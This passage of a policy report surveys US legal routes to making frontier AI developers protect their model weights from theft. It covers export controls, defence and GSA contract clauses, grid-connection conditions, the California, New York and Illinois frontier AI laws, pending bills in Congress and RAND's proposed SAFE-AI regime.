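| Send weights abroad | Probably, but no current control is written for weights | Protection for the copy held abroad |
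| Let a foreign employee in the US handle the weights | Probably, if Commerce controls weights again | Limits on how staff open and copy them |
| Let foreign customers query a model kept in the US | BIS's earlier opinions suggest not | Protection for every copy, if courts accept the condition |

The last of these would give Commerce the most influence, because few frontier developers could afford to lose all their foreign customers. The department could license a developer to serve them on condition that it reached SL3 and submitted to test attacks. It could argue that the condition is closely related to the controls' purpose, since a model that spies can steal is likely to end up with a foreign military. But it would first have to persuade a court that answering a foreign customer's question is an export. The developer could also object that Commerce was using foreign sales as a pretext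 for regulating security at home, which Congress had not asked it to do.

A security condition on licenses for foreign employees looks easier to defend. Frontier AI developers employ many foreign researchers, and export law has long covered the release of controlled technology to foreign staff. Commerce would need to put model weights back on the control list. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could control models with certain technical features through a holding category for items it has not yet classified. If the control applied to the weights themselves, Commerce could license their release to foreign staff on condition that the developer logged every access and made copying difficult. These measures would also make theft harder for American insiders and for hackers using stolen accounts.

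A developer could avoid these conditions by keeping foreign staff away from the weights. It would lose some useful people but might prefer this to an SL4 security programme. Excluding foreign staff would not stop hackers or a bribed American employee, so Commerce could lose its leverage over the developer while the weights remained easy to steal.

Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Congress could also create such a process for the security of model weights. It could require developers to secure their weights wherever they store them, so that the regulator would not have to identify an export before acting.

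## Conditions on government contracts and grid connections

The government can require better security from AI developers without regulating them directly, by making it a condition of federal contracts or data centre connections to the power grid. Such conditions bind only the companies that seek a contract or connection, so their strength depends on how badly a developer wants one.

### From self-assessment to certification

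Most defence contracts involving sensitive information include DFARS 252.204-7012, a clause from the Pentagon's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. Since the end of 2017, it has required contractors to meet 110 NIST security requirements for protecting controlled unclassified information, such as technical drawings that are sensitive but not secret. Contractors must also report cyber incidents within 72 hours and hold subcontractors that handle the information to the same terms.

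The Pentagon at first accepted most contractors' own assurances that they met its cybersecurity requirements, and the results were poor. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which has three levels, now requires a company to show that it meets the requirements before it can win a contract.

| Level | Information at stake | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
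| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company or an accredited outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | The same, where advanced hackers are a particular threat | 134 | Pentagon assessors, every three years |

Under the schedule the Pentagon adopted in 2025, new contracts could require self-assessments from 10 November 2025 and outside certification at level 2 from 10 November 2026. Level 3 follows in 2027, and the programme covers every applicable contract from November 2028.

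A contractor that lies about its security can lose the contract and, under the False Claims Act, owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties. The law firm Freshfields describes a steady run of Justice Department settlements in 2025 with companies that had accepted cybersecurity terms without doing the work to meet them. A contract clause can therefore be about as binding as a regulation for a company that has signed it.

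### Protecting the government's data

The defence clause and CMMC require a contractor to secure only the systems that handle the government's information or help to protect it. Many contractors build a separate network for this information so that assessors have less to inspect. A frontier AI developer could do the same by running a copy of its model on certified servers for the Pentagon while its researchers worked on an ordinary network. A thief could then steal the same weights from the research network.

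Newer clauses written for AI also focus on data. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, proposed a clause in March 2026 that covered any contract "for AI capabilities", according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Companies objected, and GSA narrowed the clause twice. The final version took effect on 19 October. It applies only when an agency is buying a system in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). The clause, titled "Basic Safeguarding of Data", is mainly meant to protect data, though it also requires contractors to report incidents and changes to the model.

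A proposed rule for all federal agencies would extend the protection of controlled information to commercial contracts. According to National Law Review's *CUI, FOCI, Quantum, and CMMC* (2026), the rule would generally require contractors to protect only the information the agency identifies on a form, and would exempt contracts for off-the-shelf products. A developer that sells agencies the same model it sells everyone else might try to claim that exemption.

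### The law that mentions model weights

Congress went further in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1513 directs the secretary of defence to develop a security framework for AI and then require contractors to follow it. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), covers any AI system that the Pentagon acquires and "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle", including model weights. The duty would apply to companies that develop, store or host the system, so it could reach cloud providers as well as developers.

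The framework must give priority to the most capable systems, and its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, such as the networks that carry classified information. This approach fits the threat from foreign intelligence services much better than a rule based on the sensitivity of the customer's data.

It is less clear whether the law covers the copies of the weights that a developer keeps. A developer could argue that the Pentagon had acquired only access to a model, or point out that Congress wanted the requirements "narrowly tailored" to the technology each company handles. The broader reading, that the law covers these copies, seems better because the list of components also includes source code and training data, which customers rarely receive. But even under that reading, the law would not cover a model that the Pentagon has not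 yet acquired. Developers often keep their newest models in-house for weeks or months before release, when a thief would gain the most from stealing them.

Section 1513 also requires the Pentagon to weigh better security against slower AI development, and it sets no deadline for the framework. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that the Pentagon had to give Congress a status update by 16 June 2026, and that CMMC began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 defence act. CMMC took almost six years to reach contracts. At that pace, Section 1513 would not bind anyone until late 2031, though the Pentagon should be able to move faster because Congress told it to build on CMMC.

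The Pentagon does not appear to have published a framework by early December 2026, though it may have briefed Congress privately. Section 1512 of the same act also required it to report to Congress by 31 August on the security of its own AI systems. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* says this report had to identify gaps and recommend any further powers the department needed.

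The administration has moved faster on AI contract terms that it cares about more. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. The White House budget office issued detailed instructions that December, and on 20 October 2026 the Pentagon gave its buyers standard contract language, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). Contractors have 15 business days to answer a notice about a suspect output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*, and the Pentagon can act against those that refuse to correct a violation. Security terms are harder to write and test, but the 15 months between the order and the contract language suggest that the purchasing system itself need not take six years.

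### Bills that would require reports

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 29 September 2026 that would make the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers disclose how they protect their models. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill would cover companies that have or want at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years. It would also cover large contractors that use these companies' models.

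These suppliers would have to describe their measures against theft of model weights, report known or suspected thefts, and recertify the information at least every 90 days. They would have 72 hours to report anything that posed an acute national security risk. The reports would apparently cover a supplier's models in general, including those never sold to the Pentagon, which would close the gap in Section 1513. But the bill, like Biden's reporting order under the Defense Production Act, would not set a minimum level of protection.

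The bill's notification system grew out of a bill that Gillibrand introduced in June. According to Defense One (2026), the June bill would give contractors three days to report a security breach, including theft of weights, and seven days to report worrying behaviour by a model.

Congress could add such terms to the defence act, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. The fiscal 2027 version was nearly final in early December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The House had passed its draft in July with a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes another provision, which would have changed the Pentagon's purchasing rules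 to keep government data from being disclosed without authorisation or used to train commercial models. This provision, too, would have protected the customer's data more than the developer's weights.

### Approving developers before agencies can buy

Mitch and colleagues outline a scheme called SecureAI Authorization for the whole federal government. It would extend FedRAMP, the GSA programme that checks the security of cloud services before agencies use them. The White House budget office would issue a policy memorandum, and the council that writes federal purchasing rules would add a clause requiring authorisation for AI systems.

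GSA would decide how much harm a compromised model could do in its intended use. The developer would then choose an accredited assessor to test its security, and submit the results with a security plan. If GSA authorised the model, agencies could buy it for a set period, perhaps two years. The developer would have to report incidents, scan for vulnerabilities and undergo another assessment after a major update. GSA could revoke the authorisation, or suspend it, which would stop the developer from taking on new federal work.

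The required security level would depend on which government data a model handled. Models handling personnel or financial records would need SL1 to SL3, those handling law enforcement or critical infrastructure data would need SL4, and those handling secret or top secret data would need SL5. This makes sense for protecting the data but not the weights. A developer could sell its most powerful model for personnel work and secure it only to SL3, even though stolen weights would be just as dangerous as if the model had been sold to an intelligence agency.

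The top tier requires SL5, but RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach it. Enforcing that requirement strictly then would have kept every frontier model out of classified work. Agencies would probably have demanded exceptions, and developers have little reason to spend heavily on meeting a rule with many exceptions.

Mitch and colleagues expect this approach to take effect sooner than a new statute because it uses existing purchasing rules. They rate it medium on security and likely compliance because developers could stay out or settle for a lower tier. A later administration could also withdraw the memorandum, as EPA did with its memorandum on water systems.

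In a letter to the administration on 11 May 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the government test frontier models before release for their ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons development, and deny contracts to companies whose models failed, according to the broadcaster CNA. The review would apply to companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead work on the requirements, and Congress would create a permanent office in the Commerce Department to enforce them.

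This review would examine what a model can do, so a developer with poor security might pass it. A model could pass because it refused dangerous requests, but anyone who stole the weights could remove the refusals. Testing how well the developer protects its weights would address this problem, though reviewers would have to inspect the company as well as its model.

### Declining the business

Federal contracts may be too small to pay for strong security. Four frontier AI developers won Pentagon contracts in 2025 worth up to $200 million each, according to The Vanguard USA. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $200 million is 1 percent of a year's sales. If the contract's conditions required an extra $1 billion a year in security spending, the developer would lose money by accepting it.

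Some developers would accept anyway, if they already planned to spend most of the money or thought that government approval would attract banks and other cautious customers. Crowell & Moring expect the Pentagon's requirements to influence security standards in the wider market, because the department buys so much. Developers may also value a good relationship with the government, or access to threat intelligence, more than the contract itself.

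A developer can lose the Pentagon's business and keep operating, as Anthropic has. The two have been in a dispute over limits on military use of Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon left the company out of agreements with eight others in May 2026. But the supply-chain designation had effects well beyond lost sales. Anthropic won one case over it in August and has asked the full D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to rehear another. It is still uncertain how far the government can lawfully punish a developer that rejects its terms.

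The government would have more influence over the cloud companies that host frontier models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell agencies many services besides AI, so they would find it harder to give up federal work. A contract clause requiring them to protect every frontier model on their servers could apply to models from developers with no federal contracts. It would not cover weights that developers keep in their own data centres, and the cloud companies would resist a clause that covered their private customers.

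### Why data centres worry the grid's rule-makers

Developers may find electricity harder to give up than government contracts. By February 2026, the utility Dominion had requests from large customers for about 70 gigawatts of power, nearly three times the highest demand it had ever served. The Institute for Progress (IFP, 2026), a technology policy think tank, argues that waiting for a grid connection now limits how fast developers can build.

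NERC is concerned about how quickly these customers' demand can change. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from moment to moment. An aluminium smelter changes its consumption slowly enough for operators to react, but tens of thousands of AI chips can stop or start together in a fraction of a second. In July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia caused data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts to switch to backup power at almost the same time. Grid operators kept the system stable, but they had not expected to lose so much demand at once.

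An intruder who took over the software that manages a large data centre's power use could also deliberately start and stop its work repeatedly, producing swings in demand that the grid was not built to handle. NERC's task force on large customers has described such a scenario.

On 4 May 2026, NERC published a voluntary guideline on large new customers. It recommends that data centres separate their networks, encrypt and authenticate communications, control remote access, check suppliers and test their defences with simulated attacks. On the same day, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious, because grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for computing loads. Grid companies had to report their response, but IFP notes that the alert did not legally require them to carry out the recommended actions.

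NERC had also begun work on binding rules. In April 2026, it proposed registering "computational load entities", broadly those with at least 20 megawatts of demand that connect at 60 kilovolts or more. NERC had rarely regulated electricity customers before, but its authority covers "users" of the bulk power system as well as owners and operators, so it can include data centres. NERC promised to file the registration criteria and a first standard with FERC by 31 December 2026. IFP expected no enforceable duties on data centres before 2028.

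That first standard was not going to cover cybersecurity. In May, the drafting team listed its priorities as sharing data, studying new connections, monitoring equipment and communicating with grid operators. ERCOT had suggested leaving cybersecurity for a second phase, and the team had not set a date for one.

### Faster connections in exchange for security

IFP wanted FERC to act sooner. Since October 2025, FERC had been considering new terms for connecting large customers, including a faster route for those willing to use less power during shortages. It had promised to act by the end of June 2026, and IFP published its proposal before the decision.

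Under the proposal, a data centre could use the faster route only if it first secured the systems that affect the grid. It would need to separate its power controls from its office network and its AI computing, use multifactor authentication for remote access, and control changes to the software that manages its electricity demand. It would have to tell the grid operator promptly about any intrusion that could affect its consumption. An outside party would confirm these measures before the power came on and check them periodically afterwards. FERC would also order NERC to write permanent security standards for data centres.

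Getting electricity sooner could be worth much more to a developer than a Pentagon contract. The $10 billion computing cluster in the earlier example would lose about $1 billion in value for every six months its electricity was delayed, five times the maximum value of one of the 2025 contracts. The controls IFP proposed would probably cost far less than that for a data centre of that size.

A developer could refuse the bargain by waiting for an ordinary connection or building its own power plant. IFP points out that a private plant needs expensive backup generators, so most developers would presumably prefer the grid. However, a cloud provider or landlord often signs the connection agreement. That company could secure the building's power controls by itself, but would need its tenant's cooperation to protect the tenant's model weights.

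### Whether a grid regulator could protect weights

IFP limited its conditions to systems that affect the grid, which is probably as far as the law allows. Section 215 of the Federal Power Act is about keeping the bulk power system running, and stealing a model does not cause a blackout.

IFP would put the conditions on faster connections into the terms of electricity service, which FERC regulates under a different part of the act. That part requires terms to be just and reasonable, but this does not let FERC pursue every worthwhile goal. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the Supreme Court held that FERC's predecessor had no general power to fight job discrimination at utilities under its duty to serve the public interest. It could consider discrimination only where the discrimination affected matters the agency regulated, such as rates. A court would probably treat the theft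 of model weights the same way.

FERC could argue that stolen weights endanger the grid indirectly, because foreign hackers could use a stolen model to attack power plants. IFP cites a test in which a version of Anthropic's Mythos completed a simulated attack on a power plant's cooling tower in three of ten attempts. But the same reasoning would let FERC regulate any company whose software might help a hacker, and a court would probably want clear permission from Congress for a power that broad.

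Some controls would protect both the grid and model weights. The software that schedules training jobs affects how much electricity a data centre uses, and it may also have access to saved copies of a model. FERC could reasonably require strong protection for that software because an intruder could use it to disturb the grid. Separating the power controls from the AI computing systems would also block one route to the weights. FERC would have a much weaker case for requiring limits on outgoing data or checks on researchers with access to the weights, because neither has much to do with electricity.

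The government has more freedom to set conditions when it owns the land. In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal sites for AI data centres, on terms that included security standards for any model weights kept there. President Trump revoked the order that July. Another president could offer similar leases, although a developer could keep copies of the same weights elsewhere with weaker protection.

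## State laws and bills in Congress

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires large AI developers to address the security of their model weights. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to write a security framework for its AI suppliers, but congressional proposals covering AI developers in general have not become law.

Most of these measures mention safety plans, audits or incident reports, so they are easy to confuse. The important difference for preventing theft is whether a law requires developers to secure their model weights to a set standard, requires them only to publish how they secure them, or covers only the testing and release of models. A developer could comply fully with a testing law and still keep its weights on a poorly protected server.

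### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, in the previous year.

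SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The law does not name any controls or describe the attackers the developer must be able to stop. A developer that promised only SL2 in its framework would satisfy the cybersecurity requirement, and one that promised less probably would too.

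But a developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53, and the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The law is a mandate, although California can enforce only what the developer chose to promise. This gives developers a reason to promise little. Suppose one developer commits to hardware output limits on every weight store, while another promises "appropriate safeguards". If each leaves a weight store unprotected, only the first has clearly broken the law.

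SB 53 limits this problem a little. Developers must explain how they incorporate national and international standards, and must not make materially false statements about their compliance. They can weaken their frameworks, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They can also redact details to protect their cybersecurity, which is sensible but may leave outsiders with little to check.

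SB 53 does not define the word "unreleased," which could cause disputes. If it refers to models that are not yet on sale, the clause stops protecting a model's weights on the day customers can use the model. The word more naturally refers to the weights themselves, which many developers keep on their own servers even after releasing the model. This broader reading also fits the purpose of the law better.

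Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. A theft of weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a developer would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model if no one was hurt. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists several changes that weakened the bill, including narrowing some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

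California does not require audits, so it may have to rely on employees to report that a developer has ignored its own framework. SB 53 protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. A security engineer who guards model weights would probably qualify, but might first have to show that the job involves those risks.

### New York's RAISE Act

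New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought it close to California's law. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, both states require developers to publish frameworks that explain their cybersecurity practices. New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

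Sources disagree on the maximum penalty under New York's RAISE Act. BillTrack50 lists $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* gives a cap of $1 million per violation. Even $3 million is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

New York's amended act also gives the Department of Financial Services broad authority to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department has regulated the cybersecurity of banks and insurers for almost a decade, so it has experience that few other state agencies have. It might try to set minimum controls for model weights.

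A developer could challenge such a rule on much the same ground the states used against EPA's water memorandum. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* states that legislators intend "to create more transparency", and a duty to install particular defences goes well beyond that. New York's courts have been strict about this kind of expansion. In 2014, the state's highest court struck down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks because the city's health board had made a policy choice that belonged to elected legislators. A rule requiring developers to publish more detail about their security would be easier to defend in court.

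### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. It copies California's clause on unreleased weights almost word for word. It adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, a requirement that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls the first of its kind in the country.

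Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays the requirement for a framework, including its part on model weights, until 1 January 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* omits this delay, reporting that most of the law applies from 1 January 2027 and that only the audits wait until 2028. In 2027, large developers will have to file a disclosure statement, pay a fee and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The delay should matter little, because the same companies already need a framework in California.

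The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and decide whether the developer has "substantially complied". The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive documents on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking, which should reduce the risk that the audit leaks useful information to a thief.

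The audit would check whether a developer follows its own framework, for example by logging every access to its weights as promised, but not whether that framework is strong enough to stop an attacker. TSA's pipeline inspectors also check whether a company is following its own plan, but TSA has to approve that plan first, while nobody in Illinois approves a developer's framework. The law also calls for auditors with access to expertise in "the safety of frontier models", which is different from expertise in keeping foreign hackers out of a network.

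| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Minimum security for weights | None | None in the act | None |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, possibly $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

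The Illinois penalties come from the engrossed bill, an earlier version of the text published by the Illinois General Assembly.

The three states' laws apply to any developer whose models are available to users there, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. In practice, that means every major frontier AI developer. But according to SB 53's findings, the leading developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of publishing frameworks. The laws make that practice harder to abandon, but they may do little to raise the level of protection.

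### The Senate bill that would have required security standards

Near the end of the 2023–2024 Congress, Republican Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues from both parties introduced a bill that went further than any of the state laws. Section 7 of the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), or S. 5616, would have required CISA to "develop or identify cybersecurity standards" for frontier developers "to safeguard artificial intelligence model weights and other sensitive information". CISA would have worked with the NSA, NIST and a new AI office in the Commerce Department.

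Section 8 would have made the standards binding by stating that a developer "shall implement" them. The Commerce office could have fined a company up to $1 million for each day it failed to comply, and the attorney general could have asked a federal court to enforce the requirement. Companies would have reported on their own compliance, and the office could have decided how to verify it.

The bill set one-year deadlines for several other rules but none for CISA's security standards, so CISA could have taken years to write them. It also authorised $50 million for the new Commerce office but no money for CISA. It covered only developers with a model "accessible to users in the United States". The standards might therefore not have applied to a company that kept its only powerful model for internal use, even though a thief would value that model as highly as a released one.

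Under the more controversial part of S. 5616, developers would have had to evaluate each covered model for its ability to help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. The office could then have spent up to 90 days reviewing the model and blocked its release if the developer had not reduced those risks enough. If Chinese developers are only about six months behind, a 90-day wait is a serious drawback. Congress could avoid this delay by reviving section 7 without the release review, because a developer can protect its weights without asking permission to sell its model.

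The senators introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, two weeks before that Congress ended, and it expired without a vote.

### The proposals of 2026

Members of Congress have since focused more on dangerous models and rogue AI agents than on theft. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in June 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill would require independent audits, ongoing safety assessments and reports of AI and cybersecurity incidents. It would also let the commerce secretary restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties.

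The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty could be valuable if it covers thefts of model weights that have not yet hurt anyone, which the California and Illinois laws do not cover. But developers would report a theft only after it happened, and Crowell & Moring's summary of the bill mentions no minimum standard for protecting weights. The bill therefore seems to belong with the laws on testing and release.

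The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democratic Representative Ted Lieu plans to promote, would require companies to maintain "a technical capability" to shut down their AI systems. A developer can shut down a model on its own servers, but not a stolen copy running in another country. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until Congress creates a safety agency. A pause might leave fewer new models to steal, but it would not protect existing ones.

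Anthropic has drafted its own bill and shared it with members of Congress. The draft is based on the company's June framework, which would limit the rules to companies that develop very large models and either have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would let the rules cover well-funded companies with little revenue, which escape the main duties under the state laws no matter how valuable their model weights are.

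Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would require developers to test models, publish safety plans, report major incidents and undergo regular reviews by outside evaluators. It does not mention a required level of security for model weights. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable risk of soon causing a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model. Anthropic had an obvious reason to want a judge involved, since a Commerce letter had led it to switch off two of its models in June without a court hearing.

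| Measure | What it would do about weights | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | Require developers to meet federal security standards | Expired in January 2025 |
| S. 5601, the Banks–Gillibrand bill | Make large Pentagon suppliers report how they protect them | Introduced in September |
| FRONTIER Act | Require audits and reports of cybersecurity incidents | Introduced in June |
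| AI Kill Switch Act | Nothing direct; require a way to shut systems down | Sponsor plans to promote it in the next Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Nothing direct; pause advanced development | Introduced in September |
| Anthropic's draft | No minimum standard in the published summary | An early private draft in November |

Several other proposals are still outlines. Senator Maria Cantwell's policy framework would require prompt reports of failures in critical safeguards. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has proposed mandatory reporting of breaches. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would have NIST lead a process for testing models. It is unrelated to RAND's similarly named SAFE-AI proposal, which is about security.

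### RAND's design for a federal regime

Mitch and colleagues propose a much fuller plan than any of these bills, called Securing Advanced Frontier Environment–AI (SAFE-AI). Congress would create an AI Safety and Security Institute in the Commerce Department. The institute would require developers of high-risk, general-purpose models to prevent the theft, misuse or compromise of those models.

A developer would first register its model and assess its own security. The institute would then place it in a tier, based mainly on training computation. The strictest tier, which combines fixed controls with defence against state hackers, would use the same 10^26 threshold as the state laws.

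Next, the developer would submit a security plan. Officials would decide whether to approve it and inspect the company in person. After approval, the developer would face regular audits, send the institute quarterly risk reports and report any incidents. Government specialists would try to break in, and employees would have a protected way to report problems.

If the institute found a weakness, it could order the developer to follow a corrective plan. It could impose rising fines, publicise the violation, or suspend the developer's operations. The proposal therefore has all four parts of a working regime that the same researchers found in other industries, while the bills and state laws have weaker versions of some of them.

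| | SAFE-AI | S. 5616 | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the security standard | A new federal institute | CISA | The developer |
| Who checks | Officials, auditors and government hackers | The developer, with any checks the Commerce office adds | An outside auditor chosen by the developer |
| Largest fine | From $10 million, plus up to $5 million a day | $1 million a day | $1 million, then $3 million |
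| Power to stop operations for poor security | Yes | Only through a court | None specified |

If a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue left a critical weakness in place for 78 days after the first fine, the initial $10 million and the daily $5 million under SAFE-AI would total $400 million, which is also the proposed cap of 2 percent of revenue. The maximum under S. 5616 for those 78 days would be $78 million. California could collect $1 million, unless a court counted each day or each unprotected copy as a separate violation.

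Mitch and colleagues rate SAFE-AI highly for security and likely compliance, but poorly for limiting the burden on industry. They based these ratings on their own judgement, and assumed that Congress would give the institute enough money and that the institute could find capable staff.

### Cost, staff and protection for incumbents

Mitch and colleagues themselves expect "steep industry burden and costs" from SAFE-AI. The state laws are much less burdensome, largely because developers choose the practices they must write down and follow. Congress could reduce the burden of a federal regime by applying the strictest tier only to models that a foreign government would try hard to steal. Some burden would remain, because the protection depends partly on restricting researchers' access to the weights.

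A new institute might also lack the skill to judge the plans it received, and the number of plans could grow quickly. Crowell & Moring wrote in 2026 that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations, but cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If reviewing and inspecting each model took 500 hours a year, roughly six times the time TSA spends on a pipeline operator, 200 models would take 100,000 hours a year, the work of about 48 full-time employees.

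That is a small agency by federal standards. S. 5616 would have let its new office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil-service rules and set their pay freely, which would have helped it compete with AI companies for staff. Congress could also charge developers a fee, as in the engrossed Illinois bill, which made each large developer pay its share of the state's administrative costs. Fees would give the regulator steadier funding, but it would still have to find experts in foreign espionage.

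Critics also worry that regulation will entrench the largest companies. A high computing threshold can exempt newcomers, but less reliably each year, because better chips make a training run of 10^26 operations cheaper. Smaller companies then exceed the threshold with models that are no longer near the frontier. The state laws protect these companies by applying the main duties only to developers with $500 million in revenue. For a security law, updating the computing threshold would be better than adding a revenue test, since a small company can own weights worth stealing. California's technology department must recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, though only the legislature can change them.

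Established developers could also shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic supported SB 53 and has now written its own federal bill, which makes some suspicion reasonable. But a company can support a rule because it already complies, because the rule would hold back rivals, or because it thinks the rule is needed. A bill's text is better evidence of its likely effects than its supporters' motives are. If a bill requires no more security than the largest developers already have, it will not make their model weights safer, although it might force a careless rival to catch up.

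### Whether federal law should override the states

Congress can override state law, a power called preemption. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which does not. Developers generally prefer a ceiling because it gives them one set of rules. S. 5616 had no clause overriding state law, while Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

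The case for one national rule is stronger for model weights than for many other parts of AI policy, because a developer cannot protect the same file to different standards for Californians and New Yorkers. Defending against foreign spies is also normally a federal responsibility, and state auditors are unlikely to see classified warnings about them. But the burden of complying with several states is still modest, because the three existing laws are so similar that one framework could probably satisfy all of them.

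A federal ceiling could even reduce the protection of weights. If Congress required developers to test their models for dangerous abilities but barred states from regulating AI risk, developers would no longer have to publish and follow a plan for protecting their weights, and no federal requirement would replace that duty. A law that preempts the state frameworks should therefore contain its own security duty. Illinois's statute sets a similar condition. It lets developers comply by following a federal rule that the state designates, but only if the rule addresses catastrophic risk in an equivalent way and requires independent audits.

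Politicians have been fighting over federal preemption of state AI laws since 2025. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Pozza, Scott and White describe the RAISE Act as "in tension with" the administration's push for a single federal law. When Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he blamed the federal government for the patchwork of state laws. Capitol News Illinois reported him as saying that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had "so far been unwilling".

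An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force would need to challenge it in court. It could argue that states are regulating business outside their borders. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs, even though most affected farms were in other states. Companies could also claim that a duty to publish a framework violates the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. In 2024, a federal appeals court accepted that kind of claim against a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and disinformation. States have a better chance of defending a requirement to describe cybersecurity practices, because a factual account of those practices is less controversial. A direct duty to secure the weights would avoid most of this problem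 because it regulates conduct rather than speech.

### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, while Trump remains president. When the new Congress meets in January, every bill the current one has not passed will expire. Obernolte, Sanders and the other sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills and find new co-sponsors.

Democrats will choose the committee chairs, who decide which bills get hearings. Warner may lead the Senate Intelligence Committee, which would be well suited to examine attempts to steal American models. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator, will join the House. He wants federal safety standards stronger than SB 53's, with independent verification and fines.

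The election may do less for the security of model weights than for other AI issues. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that many were thinking about electricity, water and noise. Members of Congress can respond to those complaints without addressing the theft of model weights.

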